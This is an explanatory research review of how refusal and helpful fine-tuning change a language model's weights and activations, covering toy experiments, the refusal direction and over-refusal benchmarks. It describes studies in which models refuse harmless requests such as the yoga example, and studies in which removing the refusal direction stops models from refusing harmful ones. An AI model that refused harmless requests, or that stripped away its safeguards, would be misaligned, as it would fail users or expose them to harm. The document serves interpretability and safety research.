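# How Refusal Examples and Helpful Examples Change a Language Model Internally

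## Refusal examples, helpful examples and how their effects are measured

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on requests paired with suitable replies. Most of these replies are helpful answers, and the rest are refusals of requests for things like a phishing email or a recipe for explosives. The resulting assistants refuse most openly harmful requests, but they still answer some harmful ones and refuse some harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

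Researchers do not know whether refusal examples and helpful examples change a model in the same way. Learning to refuse might build new mechanisms for detecting harm, or it might do little more than teach the model a new way to begin a reply. Researchers have studied this by comparing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before and after training, by reading and altering its internal state, and by changing the training data and counting refusals.

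### What the training data look like

A refusal example is a harmful request with a reply that declines it, and a helpful example is a harmless request with a reply that answers it. The table shows an invented pair.

| | Refusal example | Helpful example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | How can I print fake banknotes at home? | How can I print photographs at home? |
| Reply to imitate | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Counterfeiting money is a crime and can lead to prison. | Use glossy photo paper, pick the printer's highest quality setting, and let each sheet dry before you stack it. |

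The pair follows the pattern of two public datasets. Alpaca contains everyday instructions with answers, and Safety-Tuned LLaMAs contains harmful requests with safe replies. Kim and Kim (2026) mixed the two to train their models in *Refuse without Refusal*. The refusal in the table is a stock statement followed by a reason, a structure Kim and Kim counted in 1,922 of the 2,163 replies in the safety dataset.

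Supervised fine-tuning treats the two columns identically. The model processes the request and then the reply, one token at a time, and training adjusts the weights so that each token of the reply becomes more probable given everything before it. For a request x and a reply with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

ℓ(x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The formula has no term for harm and none for refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective for a mixed dataset as a weighted sum:

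L = a · L_refusal + (1 − a) · L_helpful

Here L_refusal is the sum of ℓ over the refusal examples, L_helpful is the sum over the helpful ones, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the model trains on refusals alone. The value of a changes how strongly each group influences training, but not the kind of influence it has. In practice, this strength matters a good deal for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Because both terms are sums, the balance also depends on the number of examples in each group. Xue and colleagues used 248 helpful examples in some runs and about 22,000 in others, so the same a gives those runs very different balances if the formula is taken literally.

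So if refusal examples and helpful examples change a model differently, the cause must be the data, including how the data compare with what the model already predicts.

### Three differences that travel together

The obvious difference between a refusal example and a helpful example is whether the request is harmful, but harm seldom depends on a single word. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) points out that designing a bomb is harmful, while designing a cycle or giving the history of bombs is not. To track harm properly, a model has to combine the verb with its object. A model that merely reacts to the word "bomb" would do just as well on a training set in which every request is plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Borderline examples, which are helpful examples whose requests sound harmful, distinguish the two kinds of model.

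Refusals in a dataset also tend to open with nearly the same words, while the openings of helpful replies vary with the question. In an extreme case, Jain and colleagues built an artificial training set that represents every refusal with a single "null" token. When hundreds of examples share an opening, their weight updates add up to make that opening more likely, and this would happen even if the phrase had nothing to do with safety. Some apparent effects of training on refusals may therefore come from the repeated wording.

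The remaining difference is surprise, meaning whether the reply contradicts or confirms what the model would have produced anyway. Training makes larger corrections on surprising tokens. Suppose a model that already follows instructions gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.001 and the first token of a helpful reply a probability of 0.9. The losses on those tokens are −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9 and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score, before scores are converted to probabilities, is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. The size of the slope is therefore 0.999 for the refusal and 0.1 for the helpful reply, so training pushes up the refusal token's score about ten times as strongly. This effect shrinks as refusals become likely. It should also be weaker further into the reply, since "can't" is a likely next word after "I'm sorry, but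 I" even for a model with no safety training.

How surprising an example is depends on the model as much as on the example. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave 200 harmful requests to an early instruction-following model from the company Mistral, with no safety prompt. The model fully refused 23.5% of them and partly refused another 12.5%. A refusal example for one of those requests would have at least partly matched what the model already did. Conversely, a helpful borderline example can contradict a model's behaviour once the model has begun to refuse questions about killing Python processes.

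In an ordinary dataset, the typical refusal example has a harmful request, a stock opening and an unexpected reply, and the typical helpful example has none of these. Because the three properties tend to occur together, comparing a model trained on refusals with one trained on helpful examples can't show which property caused a difference. A better experiment varies one property and holds the other two constant. Kim and Kim, for instance, moved, reworded or deleted the stock statement while keeping the harmful requests and the reasons for refusing the same. This isolates the form of the reply fairly well, although changing the wording also changes how unexpected the reply is.

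### Where safety training comes in

Jain and colleagues divide a chat model's training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This stage produces a base model and gives it nearly all of its knowledge and skill. Instruction tuning then trains the model to follow instructions and give plausible answers to general queries. They say that a model at this point will attempt any task it is able to perform, as long as someone can put the task into words. Safety fine-tuning comes last and teaches the model to decline harmful requests, usually through refusal examples with helpful ones mixed in.

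Experiments do not always follow this order. Kim and Kim trained base models on 1,024 ordinary pairs and 256 refusal pairs together. A base model complies with requests less consistently than an instruction-tuned model, so refusal examples probably conflict less with its existing behavior. Results from the two starting points may therefore not be directly comparable.

Preference optimisation is an alternative to imitating a single correct reply. Its best-known form here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs two replies to each request, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. For a harmful request the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply is a harmful answer. Training starts from an instruction-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy of it as a reference. In its usual form the loss is

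L_DPO = − log σ( β · [ log (p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log (p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

where p_ref is the frozen copy's probability, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly departures from the copy count. The loss falls when the model favours the refusal over the harmful answer by a wider margin than the copy does. Supervised fine-tuning contains nothing like the second term. It makes the harmful answer less likely only indirectly, by making the refusal more likely.

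### Inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the standard description of what happens between input and output. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector. An attention component brings in information from the current token and those before it, and a component called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) computes something further from that token's vector alone. With x for the vector and l for the layer,

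x⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ˡ⁾ + attention⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its value at a given layer and token an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Chat models wrap each request in fixed markers that separate it from the reply. Researchers often look for refusal in the activations on the markers just after the request, because the information that determines the first word of the reply has to be available by then. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) refers to a large body of evidence that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations, where moving along a direction corresponds to more or less of the concept. Most of the tools below rely on this.

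### Tools that observe and tools that intervene

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To build one for harm, a researcher records activations on harmful and harmless requests and fits a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from BERT, an older language model. Probes could identify words' parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, yet erasing the information that such probes use barely affected the model's ability to predict text.

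The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into token scores, a step that normally happens only after the last layer. This shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there, and at what depth a refusal starts to look likely. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. It needs no labels, and the directions it finds often seem to match recognisable concepts. However, Joshi and colleagues note that automatic scores for how well a description fits such a direction can be high even on random structure, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods at probing.

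Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders are used only to observe a model, so on their own they show only correlation. To show causation, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see how the output changes.

Steering does this by adding a vector to the model's activations or by removing their component along a given direction. The refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, got its name from tests of this kind. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, one about where the Eiffel Tower is and one about where the Colosseum is. The experimenter runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation was enough to change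 it. For refusal, the same experiment copies an activation from a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

Sources disagree about how much an intervention proves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits patching with "definitive causal claims". Joshi and colleagues are stricter, and they use refusal as their worked example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. The result may also depend on where the patch came from and how strongly the experimenter applied it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) adds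 the assumption that the patch does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally idle. The stricter reading is safer for refusal, since a model may well have several ways of producing one.

### Counting refusals

Two rates describe a model's behaviour. The harmful compliance rate, called the attack success rate in many papers, is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that it refuses. Both are needed, because a model can score zero on the first by refusing every request or zero on the second by answering every request.

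XSTest, a test set by Röttger and colleagues, measures over-refusal with 250 harmless questions that use the vocabulary of harmful ones. They fall into ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and events in video games. Another 200 questions are harmful versions made with minimal edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Röttger and colleagues wrote the questions by hand, so the set is clean but small. By 2024, strong models could answer nearly all the harmless questions.

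Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to build *OR-Bench*, a set of 80,000 harmless requests that sound harmful. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into harmless ones that still sound harmful, and the researchers kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. About 1,000 of these, which at least three leading models had refused, form a hard subset. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests to check that models don't simply answer everything. Automation led to some mislabelling. In a validation sample, the three judging models passed 16% of the harmful requests as safe, from which Cui and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of the final set is harmful.

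Studies disagree on whether over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and harmful compliance trade off against each other. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave unsafe replies to 0.30% of harmful ones. The corresponding rates were 0.80% and 0.16% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 40.70% and 11.70% for Airavata-7B. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content, so a harmless answer to a harmful request is a failure in the first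 study and a success in the second. Several of the 21 models also had almost no harmful compliance, and such small differences between models make a correlation harder to detect.

Researchers also need a way to decide which replies count as refusals. A keyword judge searches the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model judge is another language model that labels the reply. Röttger and colleagues compared both with human annotators, who separated full from partial refusals, a distinction that a keyword judge cannot make.

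| Replies scored | Human annotators | Keywords | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt, harmless requests | 38% full, 21.6% partial | 48.4% | 30.4% full, 5.6% partial |
| GPT-4, harmless requests | 6.4% full, 2% partial | 13.2% | 6.4% full, 0% partial |
| Mistral without a safety prompt, harmful requests | 23.5% full, 12.5% partial | 7.5% | 26.5% full, 1% partial |

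All three methods ranked the models in the same order, but their refusal rates differed widely. In one case, keyword matching misclassified a reply as a refusal when it opened by saying sorry for the loss of a hamster and then discussed how to dispose of the body. Keyword matching did better on samples from OR-Bench, where Cui and colleagues found it within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-4's verdicts for one model and 1.2 points for another.

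Model judges also disagree with each other, more often about harm than about refusal. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges matched the main one on 94% to 95% of labels for refusal, but only 85% to 91% of labels for compliance with harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas report the same pattern. A judge's labels also depend on its instructions. When Kim and Kim scored one model's replies to a set of harmless requests, measured compliance was 75% with a lenient judge prompt, 60% with a strict one, and 58% with human annotators. With the lenient prompt, the judge gave credit for replies that skirted the question.

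Keyword judges detect refusals by their stock phrasing, which is one of the things experimenters vary, so the judges' errors can bias comparisons between models. Xue and colleagues, who use keywords to measure both rates, acknowledge that the method may miss finer judgements about safety. The problem is worse for the models that Kim and Kim trained on reasons without any stock refusal statement. When asked how to blow up a house, one of these models warned that doing so is illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions. Because the reply didn't open with an apology or "I cannot", a keyword judge could easily count it as harmful compliance. Kim and Kim used a model judge instead of keywords.

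## How refusal training changes weights and activations

Jain and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) made the most direct comparison of a refusal-trained model with one trained only to follow instructions. They concluded that safety fine-tuning adds a small change to the weights that barely affects harmless requests but pushes harmful ones in directions the old weights hardly used. The evidence is good for the toy model they built and weaker for real chat models, where later studies support some parts of the account and dispute others.

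### A toy model that learns to refuse

To control a model's whole training history, Jain and colleagues trained small transformers, with about three million parameters each, on an artificial language. Each request in this language contains operators, which represent tasks such as "design", and operands, which represent the objects of those tasks, such as a cycle or a bomb. The operands are a string of 15 to 25 tokens from a formal grammar, and each operator is a rule that replaces every token with another. Every request has two operators, and the correct answer is the result of applying both to the string in turn. If the first rule turns A into B and B into C, and the second turns B into A and C into D, then "A B" becomes "B C" and then "A D".

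Whether a request is safe depends on the combination of operator and string, as in real requests. Of the ten operators in the safety data, two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and the other six are safe with strings from one part of the grammar and unsafe with strings from another. The model learns to give the ordinary answer to safe requests and to respond to unsafe ones with the null token, which stands for a refusal, in every position.

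Jain and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and unlearning, each at two learning rates. Unlearning adds a term that makes the unwanted answer less likely. All six models scored at least 98.6% on safe requests and gave the null reply to at least 99.6% of unsafe ones. They therefore behaved almost identically on ordinary test requests, although they differed internally.

### Two clusters of activations

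For each layer, Jain and colleagues averaged the activations on safe requests and on unsafe requests, which gave two mean vectors, μ_safe and μ_unsafe. They then measured where a single request x, with activation a(x), falls between the two:

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_safe‖

τ is a request's distance to the unsafe mean minus its distance to the safe mean. It is positive when the request is closer to the safe mean and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one. If a layer doesn't distinguish safe from unsafe requests, τ stays near zero for both.

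After safety fine-tuning, τ was positive for safe requests and negative for unsafe ones, most clearly in the deeper layers. The gap was wider after DPO or unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning, and wider at the higher learning rate. A clustering algorithm without access to the labels also recovered the two groups in the deeper layers.

The unsafe cluster also changed shape. After a DPO run, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations (the top singular value's share of the total), compared with 12% for the safe cluster. The safe cluster roughly kept its original shape.

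Jain and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much the score of the model's top token changes when the input changes very slightly. Sensitivity fell for unsafe requests and rose for safe ones. These results don't show how refusal responds to small changes in the weights, which is relevant to how later training affects a model.

### The weight change behind the clusters

To find out what separates the clusters, Jain and colleagues subtracted one set of weights from the other:

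ΔW = W_safety − W_instruction

They focused on the first matrix of the MLP in the last two of the model's six blocks. A matrix takes in one vector and produces another. Some input directions may have no effect on the output, and there may be output directions that the matrix never produces. The outputs of ΔW lay mostly along directions that the old weights barely produced, which make up the left null space. ΔW responded strongly to the activations of unsafe requests and hardly at all to those of safe ones.

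A two-dimensional example shows how such a change can create clusters. Let W keep the first coordinate of its input and discard the second, and let ΔW copy the second coordinate and ignore the first:

W = [1 0; 0 0]  ΔW = [0 0; 0 1]

Suppose that a harmless request arrives as (1, 0) and a harmful one as (1, 1).

| Input | Output of W | Output of W + ΔW | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
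| (1, 0), harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), harmful | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Before the change, every later layer receives the same activations for both requests. Afterwards, the activations for the two requests are one unit apart, and those for the harmless request are unchanged. The weight change ΔW has rank one, so it responds to a single input direction and changes the output along a single direction.

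In the example, though, the second coordinate was already in the input, and W removed it. An earlier layer had already marked the harm, so the change didn't have to detect it. In the toy model, training adjusted the earlier layers too, so the shape of ΔW in the last blocks can't show whether safety fine-tuning created the harm signal or only began to use it. The example also suggests how such a mechanism would fail. A harmful request that arrives as (1, 0.1) leaves as (1, 0.1), very close to the harmless one. Jain and colleagues observed something similar with unsafe requests in forms not covered by the safety data. ΔW had little effect on them, and their activations resembled those of safe requests.

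The null-space result needs careful interpretation because chance alone would produce a large overlap between ΔW and the null space. The first MLP matrix expands a vector from 192 numbers to 768, so it can fill at most 192 of the 768 output dimensions, and at least 576 stay empty whatever the weights are. A random direction would have about 75% of its squared length in those empty dimensions.

Two further results support the finding. Jain and colleagues trained another copy of the model further on ordinary instructions, with no null tokens, and clearly less of its weight change lay in the null space. They also found the same pattern for safety fine-tuning in the second MLP matrix, which narrows from 768 numbers back to 192 and has no guaranteed empty output dimensions. In the toy model, then, refusal and helpful examples seem to change the weights in different places.

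To test causation, Jain and colleagues scaled the weight change, using W_instruction + αΔW with α between 0 and 1.5. In the two-dimensional example, this moves the harmful request to (1, α) and leaves the harmless one at (1, 0). In the toy model, the clusters similarly moved steadily apart as α grew. Raising α above 1 made the supervised model refuse more unsafe requests in unfamiliar forms, with little harm to its answers to safe ones. It did not produce this improvement in the models trained with DPO or unlearning.

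### What the null token leaves open

Every refusal in the toy experiment is the same null reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unsafe requests from the effect of a repeated reply. Nothing in the artificial language is harmful. "Unsafe" is a label for certain combinations of rules and strings, and the model learns the label only through the null reply. The experiment strictly shows what happens when a model learns to give one fixed reply to one class of inputs.

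The uniformity of refusals could explain several of the findings. A model that always gives the same reply has little need to react to small changes in the input, which is how Jain and colleagues explain the fall in sensitivity. The unsafe cluster may narrow for a similar reason. The model needs both operators and the whole string to answer a safe request, but it can discard them once it has classified the request as unsafe.

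This objection also applies to the null-space result. The null token never appears in an ordinary answer, so the model may need new output directions just to produce an unfamiliar token. The instruction-trained comparison can't rule this out, because it had no null tokens. It differed from the safety runs in the class of request and in how uniform and unfamiliar the replies were. A better control would pair unsafe requests with hundreds of different refusals, or train the comparison model to give a fixed, unfamiliar reply to some class of safe requests.

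ΔW may be selective because the safety data also contained helpful examples, and any change that made the answers to these worse would have increased the loss. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this from a real model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained all of its weights on only 4,000 refusal examples. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, and models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. When they added 12,000 helpful examples, the score was 63.4%. This suggests that refusal examples don't produce a selective change on their own, at least in ordinary training.

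The training method can make up for some of the missing helpful examples. Mou and colleagues also trained the same model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix that can use only a few directions. With the 4,000 refusal examples alone, the LoRA model kept an MMLU score of 53.5%. A smaller weight change doesn't explain the difference from full training, because LoRA changed the weights more in most layers. But LoRA moved the activations less than full training did on harmless instructions, and more on disguised harmful requests.

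### From the toy model to Llama

Jain and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They compared each pretrained model with its official chat version on short requests that pair a verb with an object. Only the chat models separated safe and unsafe requests into clusters. In Llama 2, the activations on unsafe requests had also moved further out of their original directions than those on safe requests, and this difference grew in deeper layers.

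This comparison is much looser than the toy one, because a chat model differs from its base model in instruction tuning as well as refusal training. The clusters might partly come from learning to hold a conversation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a released instruction-only version hindered their analysis of ΔW. Llama's MLP layers also widen before they narrow, so some overlap with the null space is again guaranteed, and this time there is no instruction-trained model to compare it with. The unequal movement of safe and unsafe activations is better evidence, since general chat training would presumably affect both. But the two sets of requests also differ in subject matter. In the sample that Jain and colleagues print, the safe requests involve stories, music and French, and the unsafe ones bombs, hijacking and poison.

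Official chat models also differ from one another in ways outsiders can't trace. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful test set, so comparing it with its base version would reveal little about refusal. They trained their own models from base versions because the official models' developers don't disclose their data or procedures.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared two more closely matched models. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one further round of safety fine-tuning, on harmful requests disguised as fiction, role-play and the like, together with harmless requests from OR-Bench. The models before and after differ only in this training. At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and counted how many directions were needed to describe the shift.

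The researchers needed only a few directions to account for the shift. In the first ten layers of the supervised version, one direction was enough at every threshold they tried. The number needed peaked around layer 20 and dropped back to one at the last layer. The largest direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, and smaller ones responded to cues such as a hypothetical story or an assigned role. This fits the toy result in that one direction dominates, though it is not the only one.

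However, the starting model had already been through refusal training, so Pan and colleagues measured how training extends refusal to disguised requests, not how refusal first arises. They also point out that their method finds only what training adds, so the shift would not include any ability the model already had to recognise toxic content. They did not train a comparison model on helpful examples alone, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the refusal examples.

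### How small and how local the change is

Jain and colleagues describe the change as minimal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that a model can learn refusal through a very small change, but that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights much more than it needs to. They trained three reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to decline harmful requests. When they trained all the weights of the 14-billion-parameter model, the change in most layers had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it roughly counts the directions that carry a change. But a LoRA change of rank one in each adapted matrix was enough for the model to learn refusal while keeping its reasoning ability.

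The rank-one result fits the two-dimensional example, and so does the location of the change. Adapting only the MLP's up-projection, a counterpart of the matrix that Jain and colleagues studied, gave the best trade-off between refusal and reasoning. However, the most useful layers were in the middle of the model, not at the end. A rank-one change in each of many matrices is also much more complex than a single direction for the whole model.

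Xue and Mirzasoleiman add that LoRA lost its advantage when they started from an instruction-tuned model instead of a reasoning model. Mou and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models, but found that LoRA had a large advantage. The two teams tried to preserve different skills, which may explain the conflict, but for now it is a reason not to generalise from either result.

Refusal doesn't seem to have a fixed location in the weights. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for refusal circuits, small sets of MLP neurons that can produce refusals without the rest. It found weak ones even in base models, which already refused some of the harmful requests in a test set (48% for Llama-3-8B, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B). Refusal examples can therefore strengthen circuits that a real base model formed in pretraining, whereas the toy model had to learn its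 null reply from nothing.

Yu and colleagues then followed the circuit in Llama-3-8B through safety fine-tuning. The overlap between the circuits at successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, which suggests a gradual drift, though some of it may come from the search rather than the model. Independent searches at a single checkpoint found circuits that overlapped by only 26%, so many different sets of neurons can serve the same function.

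Yu and colleagues restricted safety fine-tuning to the neurons of a circuit they had found in the base model, less than 1% of the total. Harmful compliance in Llama-3-8B fell from 50.3% to an average of 5.5% over four runs. When they instead trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons, it fell to 20.3%. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but training a random set still produced much of the reduction.

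### Whether refusals and helpful answers use separate directions

If refusal examples work through their own mechanism, they should change the weights differently than helpful examples do. To test this, Mou and colleagues trained three separate LoRA adapters on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 4,000 examples each of refusals, finance questions and programming tasks. They then compared the main input directions of each adapter's weight change with those of the original weights. The refusal change overlapped least with the original weights and did the least damage to general ability, which fits the idea that refusal training uses directions the model wasn't relying on.

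The support is modest, partly because the separation depends heavily on the training method. For refusal training, the similarity scores were typically below 0.1 with LoRA but above 0.4 with full training. Each comparison used only the top eight of several thousand directions, and two unrelated sets of eight would also score close to zero. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also already refused most harmful requests, so the refusal examples contradicted its existing behaviour less often than they would an untrained model's.

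Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) pose the most serious challenge in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned base versions of five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on safe replies to sensitive questions. They then trained the resulting models further on either 20,000 mathematics problems or a set of harmful answers. For each pair of weight changes, they took the directions that accounted for most of each change and measured how much the two sets of directions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

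All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the safety change overlapped most with the mathematics change, by a wide margin. If safety had its own directions, one might expect the safety and harmful changes to share them, since the two push the same behaviour in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues also restricted later training to the main directions of the safety change. The model then gained more in mathematics than it did with random directions, and harmful training also had a stronger effect. They conclude that any update along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, and that safety has no linear subspace to itself.

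This is strong evidence against the idea that refusal has a region of the weights to itself, but weaker evidence against the narrower claims of Jain and colleagues. The safety data combined refusals with other harmless replies, and training began from base models, so part of the weight change from safety training must come from learning to answer questions at all. That part would resemble a change from training on mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared weight changes with each other, whereas Jain and colleagues compared a weight change with the old weights. Two weight changes can overlap even if both avoid the directions that the old weights used.

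Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region for harmful requests in the activations either. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently share more of their main directions of spread with each other than with activations from mathematics prompts. But groups can spread along the same directions and still have different centres. The points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) vary only in the first coordinate, as do (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1), but the second coordinate separates the two groups. The measure τ depends on distances to the centres, so it can detect a gap that comparing the main directions of spread would miss.

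## The refusal direction

The difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless activation clusters is a vector. Arditi and colleagues computed this vector for 13 chat models and found that removing it from the activations turned refusal off, while adding it turned refusal on. The result is solid for the models they tested, but it doesn't establish what the vector represents. Later studies have found other directions with similar effects, but it's unclear whether this means that refusal has several mechanisms.

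### Computing the direction and scoring a request

At a chosen layer and token, the refusal direction is the harmful mean minus the harmless one:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Researchers call this method difference in means. The score of a new request is the projection of its activation a onto r, written r̂ · a, where r̂ is r divided by its length.

Suppose activations have only two numbers. Two harmless requests give (1, 0) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 1). Two harmful requests give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new request with activation (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The harmless mean scores 2 and the harmful mean scores 7, so the new request falls just on the harmful side of the midpoint, 4.5. Classifying requests by which side of the midpoint they fall on gives the same result as the sign of τ, the measure Jain and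 colleagues used, because both depend only on which mean is closer.

Researchers test the direction by adding r to an activation a or by subtracting the activation's component along r, (r̂ · a) r̂.

| Activation | Score | After adding r | After removing the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmful mean (5, 5) | 7 | (8, 9) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| New request (4, 3) | 4.8 | (7, 7) | (1.12, −0.84) |

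Adding r moves the harmless mean exactly onto the harmful mean. Removing the component along r sets every score to zero and makes the two means equal, although individual requests can still differ in directions perpendicular to r.

### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

Arditi and colleagues used models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful requests from four public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, which gave one candidate vector for every layer and every marker token after the request. They then used another 32 requests of each kind to pick the candidate that affected refusal most and other behaviour least.

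The final tests used 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and usually answered the harmless ones. Removing the component along r at every layer and token largely stopped them from refusing the harmful requests. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

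Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. A direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. Refusal might need several directions at once, in which case removing any of them would stop it, and several directions might each be enough to cause it.

Removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that the model did not stop refusing simply because it was broken. However, scores fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

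The selection step limits the claim somewhat, because not every difference in means would have passed it. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate vectors had excessive side effects.

### What the contrast cannot separate

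The harmful requests in these data differ from the harmless ones in several ways. They ask for something harmful, and the model refuses them. They also come from collections written to test safety instead of a collection of everyday instructions, so their topics and phrasing probably differ as well. If each property adds its own vector to the activation, difference in means returns the sum:

r = v_harm + v_refusal + v_style

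Both interventions act on the whole sum, so they show that something in r affects refusal but not which term does. For instance, if v_harm feeds into a later decision to refuse, adding it would cause refusals even if v_refusal were zero. The yoga reply seems to support this reading because it mentions danger, but a vector that only triggered refusals could have produced the same reply, since refusals in training data often mention danger too. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

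Some evidence suggests that r includes components that are not needed to control refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, removing r lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8. Wollschläger and colleagues searched directly for a vector that controls refusal with few side effects, and removing that vector lowered the score only to 56.7.

Changing which prompts are compared can help separate harmfulness from refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares refused with non-refused prompts from one dataset, instead of the usual harmful with harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by both harm and refusal, then compared refused harmful requests with answered harmful ones. The resulting direction had a cosine of between 0.47 and 0.68 with the usual one, depending on the data, where 1 means the directions are identical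 and 0 means they are at right angles. So a good part of the usual direction disappears when both groups are harmful. The comparison isn't perfect, since the refused requests may also be more blatantly harmful than the answered ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted separate harmfulness and refusal directions at different tokens.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controls for style by using 213 sets of four requests, with each set sharing a topic and format. In each set, a model should refuse one request because it is harmful and another because it can't know the answer, for example because the person doesn't exist. The other two requests are lightly edited versions that it should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70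 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

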